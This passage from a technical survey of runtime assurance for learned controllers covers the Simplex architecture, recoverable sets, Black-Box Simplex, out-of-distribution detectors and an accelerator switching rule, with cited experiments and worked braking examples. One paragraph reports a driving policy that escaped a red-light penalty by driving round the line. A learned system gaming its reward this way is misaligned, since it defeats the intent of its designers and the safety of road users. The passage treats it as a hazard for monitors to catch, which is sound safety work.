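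For a robot arm the calculation is harder. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation*, started with an MPC controller and an observer that estimates outside forces and cancels them. The observer misses fast changes and some friction. The learned policy outputs a torque $u$ to cancel the remaining disturbance $d$. If $x_k$ is the tracking error at step $k$ and $V$ is the MPC controller's optimal cost, then under the paper's assumptions

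$$V(x_{k+1})-V(x_k)\le -c\,\|x_k\|^2+L\,\|d_k-u_k\|.$$

The constant $c$ measures how strongly the controller reduces the error, and $L$ how strongly a disturbance increases the cost. In the worst case the learned torque adds to the disturbance, so that $\|d-u\|=\|d\|+\|u\|$. To keep the cost from rising whenever the error exceeds a chosen radius $r$, the researchers reserve $cr^2/L$ for the disturbance and give the policy the rest:

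$$\|u_k\|\le\frac{c}{L}\left(\|x_k\|^2-r^2\right),$$

with no correction at all inside the radius. This requires only a multiplication at each step, because the system simply scales down any torque that is too large.

With the paper's values, $c=9.65$, $L=2.02$ and $r=0.05$, an error of 0.1 allows a torque of 0.036 newton-metres. The disturbances to be cancelled were on the scale of whole newton-metres, so the strict bound would have made the policy almost useless. Kim and colleagues therefore multiplied it by 3.5 and capped the torque at 3 newton-metres. The guaranteed radius then grows to

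$$r'=\sqrt{r^2+\frac{3L}{c}}\approx 0.79,$$

about 16 times the original. The error combines joint angles and joint speeds. If all of it were in the angle of one joint, 0.79 radians would be 45 degrees, which is far too much for precise work.

The same inequality shows how much the policy can reduce or increase the error. The controller's pull balances the remaining disturbance at an error of $\sqrt{L\|d-u\|/c}$. For a disturbance of 1 newton-metre, this is 0.46 with no correction. If the policy cancels 79% of the disturbance, as it did on average in one simulated test, the error falls to 0.21. If it applies its full 3 newton-metres in the wrong direction, the error rises to 0.92.

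The researchers tested the worst case in simulation by replacing the policy with one that always pushed in the direction of the disturbance. The error stayed within the predicted limit when the bound was applied, but grew far beyond that of the controller alone when it was removed. On a real arm, the trained policy reduced the average tracking error from 25.7 to 18.5 millimetres on a circle and from 27.8 to 23.1 on a figure of eight. The guarantee is weaker than the formula implies, because $c$ is the 10th percentile of measurements from simulation, so the controller's pull was weaker than assumed in about one step in ten.

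### Learned estimates inside a search

A planner that finds good solutions but takes too long may only need help deciding where to look. In A\*, for example, a network could supply $h$, the estimate of the remaining distance. If $h$ is never more than 20% above the true distance, the path is at most 20% longer than the shortest one, as long as the search revisits a square when it finds a shorter way there. Even if the estimates are badly wrong, the path will still avoid every mapped obstacle, because the planner checks each square itself. But the path may be long, and the search may have to work through most of the four million squares on a map like Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky's, which is also a failure if the machine has a deadline.

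Other planners build a tree of paths through randomly chosen points. Kolomeytsev and Golembiovsky cite one that drew the points from a learned distribution and found paths 28% shorter in half the time, but it needed a lot of training data and could not avoid moving obstacles. If the learned distribution never places a point in a narrow doorway, the planner may never find the way through. Drawing a fixed share of the points uniformly from the whole map avoids this, though it slows the planner somewhat.

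In MPC, a learned value can replace $\bar V$, the estimated cost after the planning horizon, so that the horizon can be shorter. The limits still apply to every step within the horizon. But the usual stability proofs place conditions on $\bar V$ that a neural network may not meet, and a bad estimate can lead the machine to a state from which every continuation breaks a limit. Using the policy's proposed trajectory only as the solver's starting guess is safer, because a bad guess may slow the solver or give a mediocre solution but cannot change the limits.

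The planner makes the final decision in all these cases, so they preserve more of its guarantees than the other arrangements do, along with its limitations. For example, a learned estimate could help PDM-Closed rank its 15 candidates, but none of them would cross the centre line.

### Which method goes first

In systems that switch between methods, engineers also have to choose which one acts by default. The same two planners can behave quite differently depending on which is the default.

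*Hybrid Classical/RL Local Planner for Ground Robot Navigation* (Sharma, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a wheeled robot at Nokia Bell Labs that uses a conventional local planner by default and a learned one to avoid obstacles. The robot follows a planned route, and a local planner chooses its velocity five times a second. The conventional planner, the Dynamic Window Approach (DWA), simulates the arc that each reachable velocity would produce and picks the best. DWA drives smoothly, but getting round an obstacle takes about three successive arcs and it plans only one arc ahead. The learned planner, a policy trained with reinforcement learning, avoids obstacles better but moves slowly and jerkily. Both planners run all the time, but the robot uses the learned one only if the route ahead has looked blocked in three consecutive checks, so a single noisy reading can't cause a switch.

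The researchers ran each planner ten times in each of three situations on the real robot.

| Situation | DWA: time, collisions | Learned planner: time, collisions | Combined: time, collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight turn through a doorway | 21.8 s, 50% | 37.2 s, 0% | 21.1 s, 0% |
| Unexpected cardboard figure | 30.7 s, 100% | 28.5 s, 0% | 23.6 s, 0% |
| Pedestrian walking towards the robot | 27.5 s, 100% | 33.1 s, 0% | 27.1 s, 0% |

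On average, the combined planner was 26% faster than the learned planner and its paths were 18% shorter. The learned planner also had no collisions on its own, so the combination's safety came from it, and the conventional planner added speed and smoothness. DWA's collision rates overstate its weakness in normal use because the researchers had turned off route replanning and the robot's laser scanner could not detect objects at very short range. Thirty runs without a collision are also compatible with a true collision rate of nearly 10%.

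Nothing checks the learned planner's output while it has control, and it has control when a person may be close to the robot. Its jerky motion also returns at those times.

A satellite system from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) uses the opposite order. *Hybrid reinforcement learning enhanced trajectory planning for an ADR scenario* (Reiner, 2025) simulates the removal of the dead satellite Envisat by a spacecraft with a seven-joint arm. The spacecraft starts 3 to 7 metres from Envisat, which may be spinning at up to 5 degrees per second about its main axis. A learned policy plans the approach, and a conventional controller turns the plan into thrust and joint movements. When the spacecraft and its gripper are both close enough to their targets, classical planning takes over for the grasp.

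The policy has two layers of 128 neurons, which makes it small enough for a satellite's limited computer. It outputs the next movement of the spacecraft and of the gripper. If a movement would take the gripper outside a fixed box around the arm's base, the system sets that movement to zero. This keeps the gripper within the arm's reach and prevents the arm from hitting its own spacecraft. No similar check stops the spacecraft from flying into Envisat, so avoiding that collision depends on the policy's training.

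Reiner trained the policy on a simplified model and tested it on a detailed one that included sloshing fuel, flexible joints and sensor noise. All 100 runs succeeded without a collision, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3%. The approach took 41 seconds on average, but one run took 404 seconds because the gripper and the spacecraft hovered just short of the positions that trigger the handover. Reiner suggests a more adaptive handover condition or a time limit. The study did not include a classical planner for the approach, so it can't show whether the learned policy was needed.

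Putting the rules first makes sense when they handle ordinary situations well and the system can detect when they fail. The learned policy then acts only in the rare cases where the rules produce no acceptable action. These are the hardest cases, and the machine may already be close to an obstacle when the policy takes over, so the policy's training has to include such situations. This order works well when the car is behind the van, because the car can wait safely while the policy searches for a gap.

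Putting the learned policy first is better when it clearly outperforms the rules in ordinary operation and a simple fallback, such as stopping, is safe from any state the policy may put the machine in. This order also requires a test that detects when the policy is unreliable, which is usually harder to build than a test that detects when a planner has no options left.

### Matching the arrangement to the task

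One machine may need several of these arrangements at once, for instance a planner that sets subgoals and a filter that checks the policy's actions.

| Feature of the task | Suitable arrangement | Part with the last word | If the network outputs nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long route on a known map, with people or objects moving nearby | Planner sets subgoals for a learned policy | Learned policy | The machine may collide |
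| A few distinct options and a good model of the machine | Learned choice, with MPC enforcing all limits | MPC | Delay or a poor manoeuvre |
| Good controller whose best settings change with conditions | Learned choice among tested settings | Controller | Less accurate control, with some risk from repeated switching |
| Good controller that leaves a persistent error | Bounded learned correction | Neither: the machine carries out the sum, within any later limits | An error whose size depends on the bound |
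| Sound planner that searches too slowly | Learned estimates guide the search | Planner | A worse plan or a missed deadline |
| Rules that work in ordinary cases and reveal their failures | Switching, rules first | Whichever method has control | Possible harm in the hardest cases |
| Policy that is better in ordinary cases, with a safe fallback always in reach | Switching, learned policy first | Whichever method has control | Possible harm until the fallback takes over |
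| A limit that must hold at every step | Safety filter, added to any of the above | Filter | The filter blocks or changes the action |

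## Building a fallback that can take over in time

A fallback controller is useless if it takes over too late, for example when a car is overtaking a van and an oncoming car is already too close. Engineers therefore have to identify the states from which the fallback can still keep the system within its limits, and make sure it takes over before the system leaves those states.

### The Simplex architecture

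The standard fallback design is the Simplex architecture, which combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simpler controller that engineers trust, and a decision module that switches between them. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, developed it for factories that could not safely update their control software. They describe a plant that never adopted a research department's method for improving its yield because the last change to the control code had halted production.

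When Sha and colleagues developed their approach, engineers usually guarded against computer failures by running the same program on several computers and following the majority. This doesn't protect against a mistake in the program. It also makes upgrades difficult because a new version on a minority of the computers has no effect, while a faulty new version on the majority brings the system down. Sha and colleagues instead allowed the controllers to issue different commands. A new program could issue any commands as long as the plant stayed in acceptable states, and otherwise a trusted program took over. In their demonstration, visitors rewrote the software that balanced an inverted pendulum while it was running and added whatever bugs they wanted. The researchers report that the balancing could improve but not get worse.

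In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha later described the principle as "using simplicity to control complexity" and gave the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. A secondary controller uses the thoroughly understood control laws of the older Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in conditions where the secondary one could stabilise it.

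A learned policy suits the high-performance role because the design doesn't require anyone to verify it. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the design is meant to limit the learned controller's authority to situations where the safety conditions hold. Safety depends entirely on the other two parts, so the policy must not be able to corrupt or delay them.

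### The recoverable set

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety limit. The recoverable set $\mathcal R$ is a smaller set of admissible states from which the fallback keeps the system in $\mathcal R$ at all later times. A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a wall one metre away is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but no fallback can prevent the crash.

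The safety proof takes four steps:

1. The system starts in $\mathcal R$.
2. At each check, the decision module works out every state the system could reach by the next check, whatever the policy does. If all of them are in $\mathcal R$, the policy keeps control and the system is still in $\mathcal R$ at the next check.
3. If any of them is outside $\mathcal R$, the fallback takes over at once. The system is still in $\mathcal R$ at that moment, so the fallback can keep it there.
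4. The system therefore never leaves $\mathcal R$ and never breaks a limit.

Checking only whether the system is in $\mathcal R$ now would not be enough, because the policy could take it outside $\mathcal R$ before the next check, and the fallback has no guarantees from there.

The proof uses the range of actions the machine can carry out but assumes nothing about how the policy chooses among them. Engineers should therefore be able to retrain or replace the policy without repeating the safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems makes the safety argument depend on the policy. This can easily happen when engineers base the checks on how the policy behaved in tests, because the next version may behave differently.

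### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback guarantees braking of 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds, during which the speed stays constant. To stop, the car needs

$$20\times0.3+\frac{20^2}{2\times6}=6+33.3=39.3\ \text{m}.$$

The stopping distance at speed $v$ is $D(v)=0.3v+v^2/12$. Before the fallback takes over, the recoverable set consists of the states in which the obstacle is at least $D(v)$ away.

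The checks run every 0.1 seconds, and the policy may accelerate at up to 3 m/s². In the worst case, it accelerates at that rate for the full 0.1 seconds. The car then covers $20\times0.1+\tfrac12\times3\times0.1^2=2.015$ metres and reaches 20.3 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes $6.09+34.34=40.43$ metres, so the policy may keep control only if the obstacle is at least $2.015+40.43=42.45$ metres away.

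| Distance now | Distance after one more step | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 42.99 m | 40.43 m | The policy keeps control |
| 42 m | 39.99 m | 40.43 m | The fallback brakes now |

At 42 metres the car is still in the recoverable set, with 2.7 metres to spare, but a tenth of a second later it could be almost half a metre short.

Mehmood and colleagues use the same reasoning in a general switching rule. The decision module measures the remaining margin, computes the most it could shrink in one step, and hands control to the fallback if the margin is smaller than that. The car's margin can shrink by 3.1 metres per step, of which 2.0 is the distance it covers and 1.1 is the extra stopping distance at the higher speed.

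The guarantee fails if the braking figure is wrong. Say the road is wet and the brakes manage only 5 m/s², so that the car needs 46 metres to stop from 20 m/s. The decision module hands over at 42 metres, as designed. The car travels 6 metres during the delay and brakes over the remaining 36, and it hits the obstacle at

$$\sqrt{20^2-2\times5\times36}=6.3\ \text{m/s},$$

or about 23 kilometres per hour. The delay needs the same care. If the car kept accelerating at 3 m/s² for those 0.3 seconds, it would need 42.5 metres to stop on a dry road instead of 39.3.

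Engineers therefore have to assume the weakest braking they expect anywhere the car may drive, unless the car can measure grip reliably. If that is 5 m/s², the fallback would take over from the policy 49.3 metres from the obstacle, even on dry roads, where it doesn't need to take over that early.

### Computing the recoverable set

Most machines have no simple formula like $D(v)$, so engineers approximate the recoverable set using a model of the machine and its fallback. The approximation should err on the small side, because including an unrecoverable state may make the fallback take over too late, while leaving out a recoverable one only makes it take over earlier than necessary.

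One approach uses a Lyapunov function, a number $V(x)$ that measures how far the state $x$ is from the target and falls whenever the fallback is in control. If $V$ starts below $c$, it stays below $c$, so the states with $V(x)\le c$ form a recoverable set as long as they all satisfy the safety limits. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* for a pendulum that a trained network balances on a rotating arm. The state consists of two angles and two speeds. They used $V(x)=x^{\mathsf T}Px$, where $P$ is a matrix, and looked for the largest ellipsoid inside the region from which the fallback can rebalance the pendulum. Evaluating $V(x)$ takes less than half a microsecond.

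The true region can have an irregular shape, so an ellipsoid often leaves out much of it. Nesti and colleagues checked only the current state, without predicting the next one, because they had little computing time and expected the unused part of the region to absorb any error. They acknowledge that a guarantee requires the prediction, but skipping it caused no failures in their experiments.

Reachability analysis computes where the fallback would take the machine from many starting states. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) did this with simulations for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. They ran the fallback from 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths. From the states they accepted as recoverable, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. They then shrank the recoverable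 region by 0.05 metres, the furthest the robot can move between checks, and used the smaller region to decide when to switch.

However, the random paths had not covered sharp turns. On a test track with such turns, the robot strayed up to 0.936 metres, which was within the 1-metre limit but beyond the computed bound.

More rigorous methods track a whole set of states at once. A nonlinear system bends this set into complicated shapes, so the software encloses it in a simpler shape at each step. These enclosures include states that the machine cannot reach, and this excess builds up over time, a problem called the wrapping effect. The analysis may then fail to prove that a recoverable state is recoverable.

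Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this problem by combining the two approaches. They first prove that the fallback is stable inside a small ellipsoid around the path. They then divide the surrounding states into cells and use reachability analysis to find the cells from which the robot reaches the ellipsoid without exceeding the 1-metre limit. If a cell fails, they split it and test the parts.

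They do this before operation, separately for each range of path curvature and for several versions of the fallback. While the robot is driving, the decision module needs to consider only the curvatures the robot will meet during a recovery, and the policy keeps control if any version of the fallback could recover. The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the control period, but it depends on a correct estimate of the path ahead.

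All these methods become harder to apply as the number of state variables grows. The 2025 simulations varied only three quantities. A model of fifteen F-16 fighter aircraft with 16 variables each has 240 variables, and trying just two values of each would require $2^{240}$ starting states, or about $2\times10^{72}$. Set-based methods avoid listing every state, but tight calculations for large nonlinear systems still require a great deal of computing power.

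### Black-Box Simplex

A state is recoverable if at least one plan keeps the system safe from there on. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, therefore keep one such plan in storage at all times instead of computing the whole recoverable set. At each step:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. A fallback planner produces a plan that starts with this action and then tries to keep the system safe.
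3. The decision module checks the plan against a model. If the plan is safe indefinitely, it replaces the stored one. If it is unsafe or the check takes too long, the stored plan remains.
4. The machine carries out the first action of the stored plan and keeps the rest for the next step.

The system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan. After the first action of a safe plan, the rest of the plan is also safe, so the machine always has a safe plan to follow. The policy and the fallback planner don't need their own safety proofs, but the decision module and its model must still be correct.

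In the braking example, suppose the car is 42 metres from the obstacle and the policy proposes to hold its speed. The new plan is to drive 2 metres and then brake, which takes 41.3 metres in total, so the policy keeps control. If the policy proposes to accelerate, the new plan would take 42.45 metres, so the decision module rejects it and the car follows its stored plan and brakes. Checking the proposed action gives the policy more freedom than assuming the worst possible one.

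A second theorem states when the policy keeps control throughout. Each of its actions must lead to a recoverable state, the fallback planner must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the decision module must recognise that plan as safe. A poor fallback planner cannot make this system unsafe, but it will take control from the policy more often than necessary.

Mehmood and colleagues first tested the design on simulated robots that start on the edge of a circle and have to cross to the other side. Both controllers used model predictive control, and the researchers cut the optimisation short so that the controllers would sometimes fail. With seven robots, the fallback planner proposed paths that crossed at step 11. The decision module rejected them, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. With twelve robots, the module rejected ten proposals, but all the robots reached their targets.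 The smallest distance between any two was 1.724 units, just above the minimum of 1.7.

In the F-16 study, a simple autopilot directed each simulated aircraft in a group straight to the opposite side of a circle, which would have caused a collision in the middle. The fallback planner used neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The researchers compared Black-Box Simplex with following the networks' turn instructions directly. The networks were designed for encounters between two aircraft and proved unreliable in larger groups.

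| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

Black-Box Simplex kept the aircraft at least 1,500 feet (457 metres) apart in every case. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but Black-Box Simplex interfered less with the direct routes.

These results assume that the model is exact and that every aircraft follows the joint plan. Uncertainty makes the check harder because the decision module must then track sets of possible states instead of a single trajectory. This took only about 2 milliseconds for the seven robots, but their equations are linear and have 28 variables. The researchers did not repeat the F-16 study with uncertainty.

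Even the exact F-16 simulation may be too slow for real use. On a laptop, it ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft. Crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes, but simulating the fifteen aircraft one after another would cover only about 7 seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. Simulating them in parallel would extend this to about 110 seconds.

### Systems that cannot safely stop

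A stationary car can stay where it is for as long as necessary, but an aircraft can't, so its fallback needs another condition it can maintain until a person takes over or the policy can safely resume. Mehmood and colleagues started with a stored plan in which all the aircraft circle clockwise without meeting. Later plans ended with the aircraft flying straight and moving steadily apart. Both patterns are safe indefinitely in the model, but real aircraft run out of fuel, so a complete fallback would also have to get each one to a runway.

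*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar constraint for a battery-powered rover whose fallback is to return to the last charging station when the battery is low. The navigation fallback guarantees that the return trip uses no more energy than the rover has spent since leaving the station, so the designers know how much charge to keep in reserve. The unverified navigation controller gives no such guarantee, so the navigation system has to switch to its own fallback at the moment the mission planner turns the rover back.

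In a power grid, shutting everything down causes the blackout that the fallback is supposed to prevent. Leaving the grid as it is may also be unsafe, because if protection equipment disconnects an overloaded line, the power shifts to other lines and may overload them too. The fallback has to reduce the load on the line before the equipment disconnects it, while keeping supply and demand in balance. It can change the output of power stations or, as a last resort, cut off some customers. How early it must take over depends on how fast the power stations can respond.

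Medical devices raise the same problem. Sha describes a pump that gives painkillers when the patient presses a button. The patient acts as an unverified controller, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. Because the drug already in the body continues to act, the pump has to refuse further doses before the total becomes dangerous. Stopping a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure could itself be fatal, so a fallback would need to keep giving it at a rate that doctors consider safe and call for help.

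The car overtaking the van has two fallbacks, dropping back behind the van or finishing the pass. The policy can keep control as long as at least one of them would work. Dropping back becomes harder as the car draws level with the van, and finishing may not yet be possible if an oncoming car is close. If neither might work at some point during the pass, the car should not pull out. The decision module can check this in advance only if it assumes limits on the oncoming car's speed and acceleration. The guarantee no longer holds if the oncoming driver exceeds those limits, just as it doesn't hold if the brakes are weaker than assumed.

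### Learned policies with a fallback

Jäger and colleagues tested their 2025 path-tracking system in simulation with two reinforcement learning policies. They had stopped training one policy early so that it would drive badly. The table shows the results on the track with sharp turns.

| Controller | Average speed | Average distance from path | Greatest distance from path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 0.490 m/s | 0.164 m | 0.539 m |
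| Fully trained policy alone | 0.730 m/s | 0.305 m | 1.375 m |
| Fully trained policy with fallback | 0.492 m/s | 0.182 m | 0.708 m |
| Undertrained policy alone | 0.805 m/s | 1.092 m | 2.753 m |
| Undertrained policy with fallback | 0.500 m/s | 0.198 m | 0.936 m |

The fallback kept both policies within the 1-metre limit, which they exceeded when driving alone. But on this track the combined systems were hardly faster than the fallback alone and followed the path less accurately, so the policies added almost nothing. One reason is that the fallback, which drives at no more than 0.5 m/s, had to keep control for at least 12.45 seconds after each handover. On a gently curving track, the fully trained policy rarely needed the fallback, and the combined system was 9% faster than the fallback alone and slightly more accurate.

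Nesti and colleagues also built a rover that drives along a corridor using a policy trained with reinforcement learning. As an obstacle gets closer, the trusted software limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops the rover until a person allows it to continue. The floor was slippery, so the researchers set the distances for these steps by experiment instead of with a braking formula. The rover stopped in time when they drove it at a wall at nearly 3 m/s, its top speed. It also reacted within a tenth of a second when they threw a cardboard box in front of it.

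The side distances are less convincing. The researchers made them shorter because the corridor is only about 2 metres wide and longer ones would have caused too many unnecessary stops. They considered the shorter distances safe because the network's output could not exceed 1 m/s. The safety argument therefore depends on a property of the policy, and the Simplex architecture is supposed to avoid that dependence. In a simulated cyberattack, they doubled the network's output to 2 m/s. The trusted software slowed the rover near the walls and it reached the end of the corridor, but one run does not show that the side distances are long enough at that speed.

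The network and the fallback share a chip, but a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated parts, keeps a fault on the network's side from reaching the fallback. In the pendulum system, the network took up to 3.98 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond control cycle, and the monitor can switch to the fallback if an answer is late. The rover's fallback uses only laser distance measurements, while the policy's side also uses a camera. Separate sensing matters because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out, duplicate systems can share the same faults. A fallback that relies on the same object detector as the policy won't brake for an obstacle that the detector misses.

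A fallback can also fail because the world has changed since engineers modelled it. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) addresses this in a system that lets a policy keep learning on a four-legged robot. The fallback takes over before the robot reaches its safety limits, to allow for delays in computing, communication and the motors. It then updates its model from the latest sensor readings and calculates a new control law to bring the robot back. The safety proof still requires the remaining model error to stay within a known bound, although another mechanism estimates the error and tries to compensate if it grows too large.

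Mao and colleagues compared several methods on simulated rough ground with patches of ice. The policy in the Neural Simplex system collided with an obstacle, and the one in another fallback system fell over. On its own, the new fallback completed the course in 55.5 seconds. Together with the learned policy, it took 45.3 seconds and used 19% less energy. They list a single outcome for each method, so the comparison does not show how often any of them would fail. In separate tests on a real robot, the combined system kept the robot within its safety limits when people kicked it, pushed it or dropped a load of about 2 kilograms on its back.

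## Deciding when control changes hands

The recoverable set determines how late the fallback can take over, but it doesn't show whether the policy is making good decisions before then. A car can be well inside its recoverable set while its policy drives it past a red light. Engineers therefore often add a switching rule based on other signs that the method in control is unreliable.

### Signs of an unreliable method

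One such sign is an observation far from the training data. Engineers can summarise the training observations by their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and compute the *Mahalanobis distance* of a new observation $x$:

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how many standard deviations a point is from the mean, allowing for correlations. Suppose that faster cars in training kept longer gaps, with a correlation of 0.9 between speed and gap. A car whose speed and gap are both one standard deviation above average has a distance of 1.0. If its gap is one standard deviation below average instead, the distance is 4.5, although neither value is unusual on its own.

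The distance measures only how familiar a situation is. An oddly shaped van may trigger an alarm even if the policy would pass it without trouble, and no alarm warns of a mistake the policy is about to make in an ordinary scene. The formula also works best when the training data form a single, roughly elliptical cloud.

Disagreement among several networks is another sign. Engineers train the networks on different samples of the same data, from different starting weights, and measure how much their outputs differ. The networks tend to agree where there was plenty of data and to diverge elsewhere. But they can share a mistake. If oncoming cars always braked in the simulator, five policies trained there may all pull out in front of a car that doesn't brake.

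A low value from the critic can reveal familiar dangers, because it means the critic predicts a poor return. However, the critic learned from the same reward and experience as the policy, and its value for an unfamiliar state may be far too high. A low value also doesn't mean that the fallback would do better, since every controller gets a poor return in a traffic jam.

The simplest signal is a planner's report that it has no acceptable candidate or has run out of time. This misses errors in the planner's predictions, as well as plans that are acceptable but useless, such as waiting indefinitely behind a parked van.

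The hardest case is a policy that confidently chooses the wrong action in a state that looks familiar. The Tartu policy, for example, sometimes avoided a red-light penalty by driving round the line, at junctions that can look ordinary. Other networks trained with the same reward could learn to do the same, and the critic would rate it highly because it avoids the penalty. A separate check of the traffic rules could catch it. Hodge and colleagues note that engineers can build detectors for familiar inputs on which a model errs, but such a detector generally needs examples of the errors, which somebody must first find.

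### How well detectors work in tests

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compared eight fault detectors on a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. They introduced each of nine kinds of fault a third of the way through 20 runs, then compared every later detector score with the score at the same step of a matching run without the fault. Matching the steps matters because many scores drift during a normal run. One detector seemed to separate faulty from normal steps 90% of the time, but this fell to 54%, barely better than guessing, when the researchers compared scores from the same step.

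By the same measure, Mahalanobis distance averaged 65% and disagreement among networks averaged 72%. The best average, 87%, came from a set of models that predict the next state from the current state and action, with the error of the closest prediction used as the detector's score. No detector was best for every fault, and two faults were hard for all of them. The best result was 70% when observations arrived late, because each delayed observation is genuine and looks normal on its own, and 64% when the fault affected only the steps on which the main engine fired.

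A detector can also rank steps well and still raise the alarm too late. The prediction models took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334 to raise it, because the researchers set the threshold at the highest score in normal validation runs.

In a later paper, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), the same researchers tested fifteen detectors in six simulated environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. The faults were sensor noise, missing readings, a sudden shift in the readings and a stuck actuator. For the last column of the table, they set each detector's threshold so that about 5% of normal steps raised an alarm.

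| Detector | Faulty step scores higher than matching normal step | False alarms when 95% of faulty steps are detected | Average delay before alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 83% | 38.5% | 53 steps |
| Autoencoder | 86% | 32.9% | 31 steps |
| Disagreement among networks | 86% | 34.5% | 27 steps |
| Prediction error, several models | 92% | 22.0% | 12.5 steps |
| Forward and backward prediction, smoothed | 96% | 12.8% | 11 steps |

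An autoencoder compresses an observation and reconstructs it, and a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar input. Mittag and colleagues' detector, in the last row, predicts each step both forwards and backwards in time and averages its score over 20 steps. They recommend a version that predicts only forwards, because it separated the steps about as well and raised the alarm two steps sooner. For medium-strength faults, averaging over 20 steps instead of using each score alone improved the separation from 93% to 97% but delayed the alarm by four steps.

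Delays like these can use up the whole safety margin. At ten steps a second, a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 22 metres in 11 steps, but the braking car in the previous section had less than 3 metres to spare. A detector can prompt an earlier handover, but it can't replace the check on the recoverable set.

The tests also don't measure whether the policy made a mistake. Three of the four faults in the later study were added to recordings after the run, so the policy never acted on those faulty observations. Detectors got credit for flagging noise that might have been harmless, but not for flagging a bad decision under normal conditions.

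### Switching in a particle accelerator

*Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) presents a switching rule for an accelerator at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In the simulation, 22 magnets focus a particle beam, and a learned policy sets all their strengths at once. The policy is fast, but it was trained with the magnets in fixed positions. If a magnet moves, the beam may spread until it hits the pipe wall.

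The fallback is bounded extremum seeking, a method that improves a measured result without a model of the machine. Let $x$ be one magnet's strength and $J$ the measured cost, which is high when the beam is poor. In its simplest form, the controller changes the strength at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\sqrt{\alpha\omega}\,\cos(\omega t+kJ),$$

where $\alpha$, $\omega$ and $k$ are constants. The strength swings up and down. While a swing is raising the cost, the growing $J$ advances the cosine, so the swing ends early. A swing that lowers the cost lasts longer. If the oscillation is fast enough, the average motion is approximately

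$$\frac{d\bar x}{dt}=-\frac{k\alpha}{2}\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial x},$$

which moves the strength towards lower cost. Each magnet oscillates at its own frequency, which keeps their effects apart, and no strength ever changes faster than its cosine's amplitude allows.

*Improved Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control of Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena, Williams and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the advantage with a simple system in which the effect of the control repeatedly reverses direction. A learned policy reached the target but couldn't stay there, while extremum seeking could. But extremum seeking slows down as the number of settings grows and can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. *Planning for Change* (2026) pairs the same two methods for robots that handle objects.

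The accelerator's switching rule works as follows:

1. The researchers simulated 700,000 beam profiles by randomly varying the magnet strengths around an expert's settings. Each profile gives the beam's width and slope in two directions at 4,000 points, or 16,000 numbers in total.
2. They trained a variational autoencoder on most of these profiles. Its encoder compresses a profile to three numbers, called its position in the latent space, and its decoder reconstructs the profile from them. Training also pushes these positions towards a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1 in each dimension. An earlier version with two dimensions reconstructed the profiles less accurately and fitted a Gaussian poorly.
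3. In operation, the encoder converts the current profile to a position $z$. With a standard Gaussian as the reference, its Mahalanobis distance is simply $d=\sqrt{z_1^2+z_2^2+z_3^2}$.
4. If $d^2$ is at most a threshold $\tau$, the policy sets the magnets. Otherwise extremum seeking takes over, starting from the settings that the policy recommended.

To test the detector, the researchers gradually moved one magnet by a metre and compared the 128 resulting profiles with 8,192 ordinary ones. The ordinary profiles mostly had distances of about 2 to 4, while those with the largest displacement reached about 5 to 6. The encoder received only the beam profiles, so the profiles alone were enough to reveal the change.

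Saxena and Scheinker measured only this separation. They did not choose a threshold, report detection or false-alarm rates, or test how well the beam was controlled after a switch, and they leave the closed-loop test to future work. The study is evidence that the score responds to one kind of fault, but it does not yet show that using the score to switch control protects the accelerator.

The Gaussian model does make it possible to calculate a threshold. In three dimensions, the chance that a normal profile lies further than $c$ from the centre is

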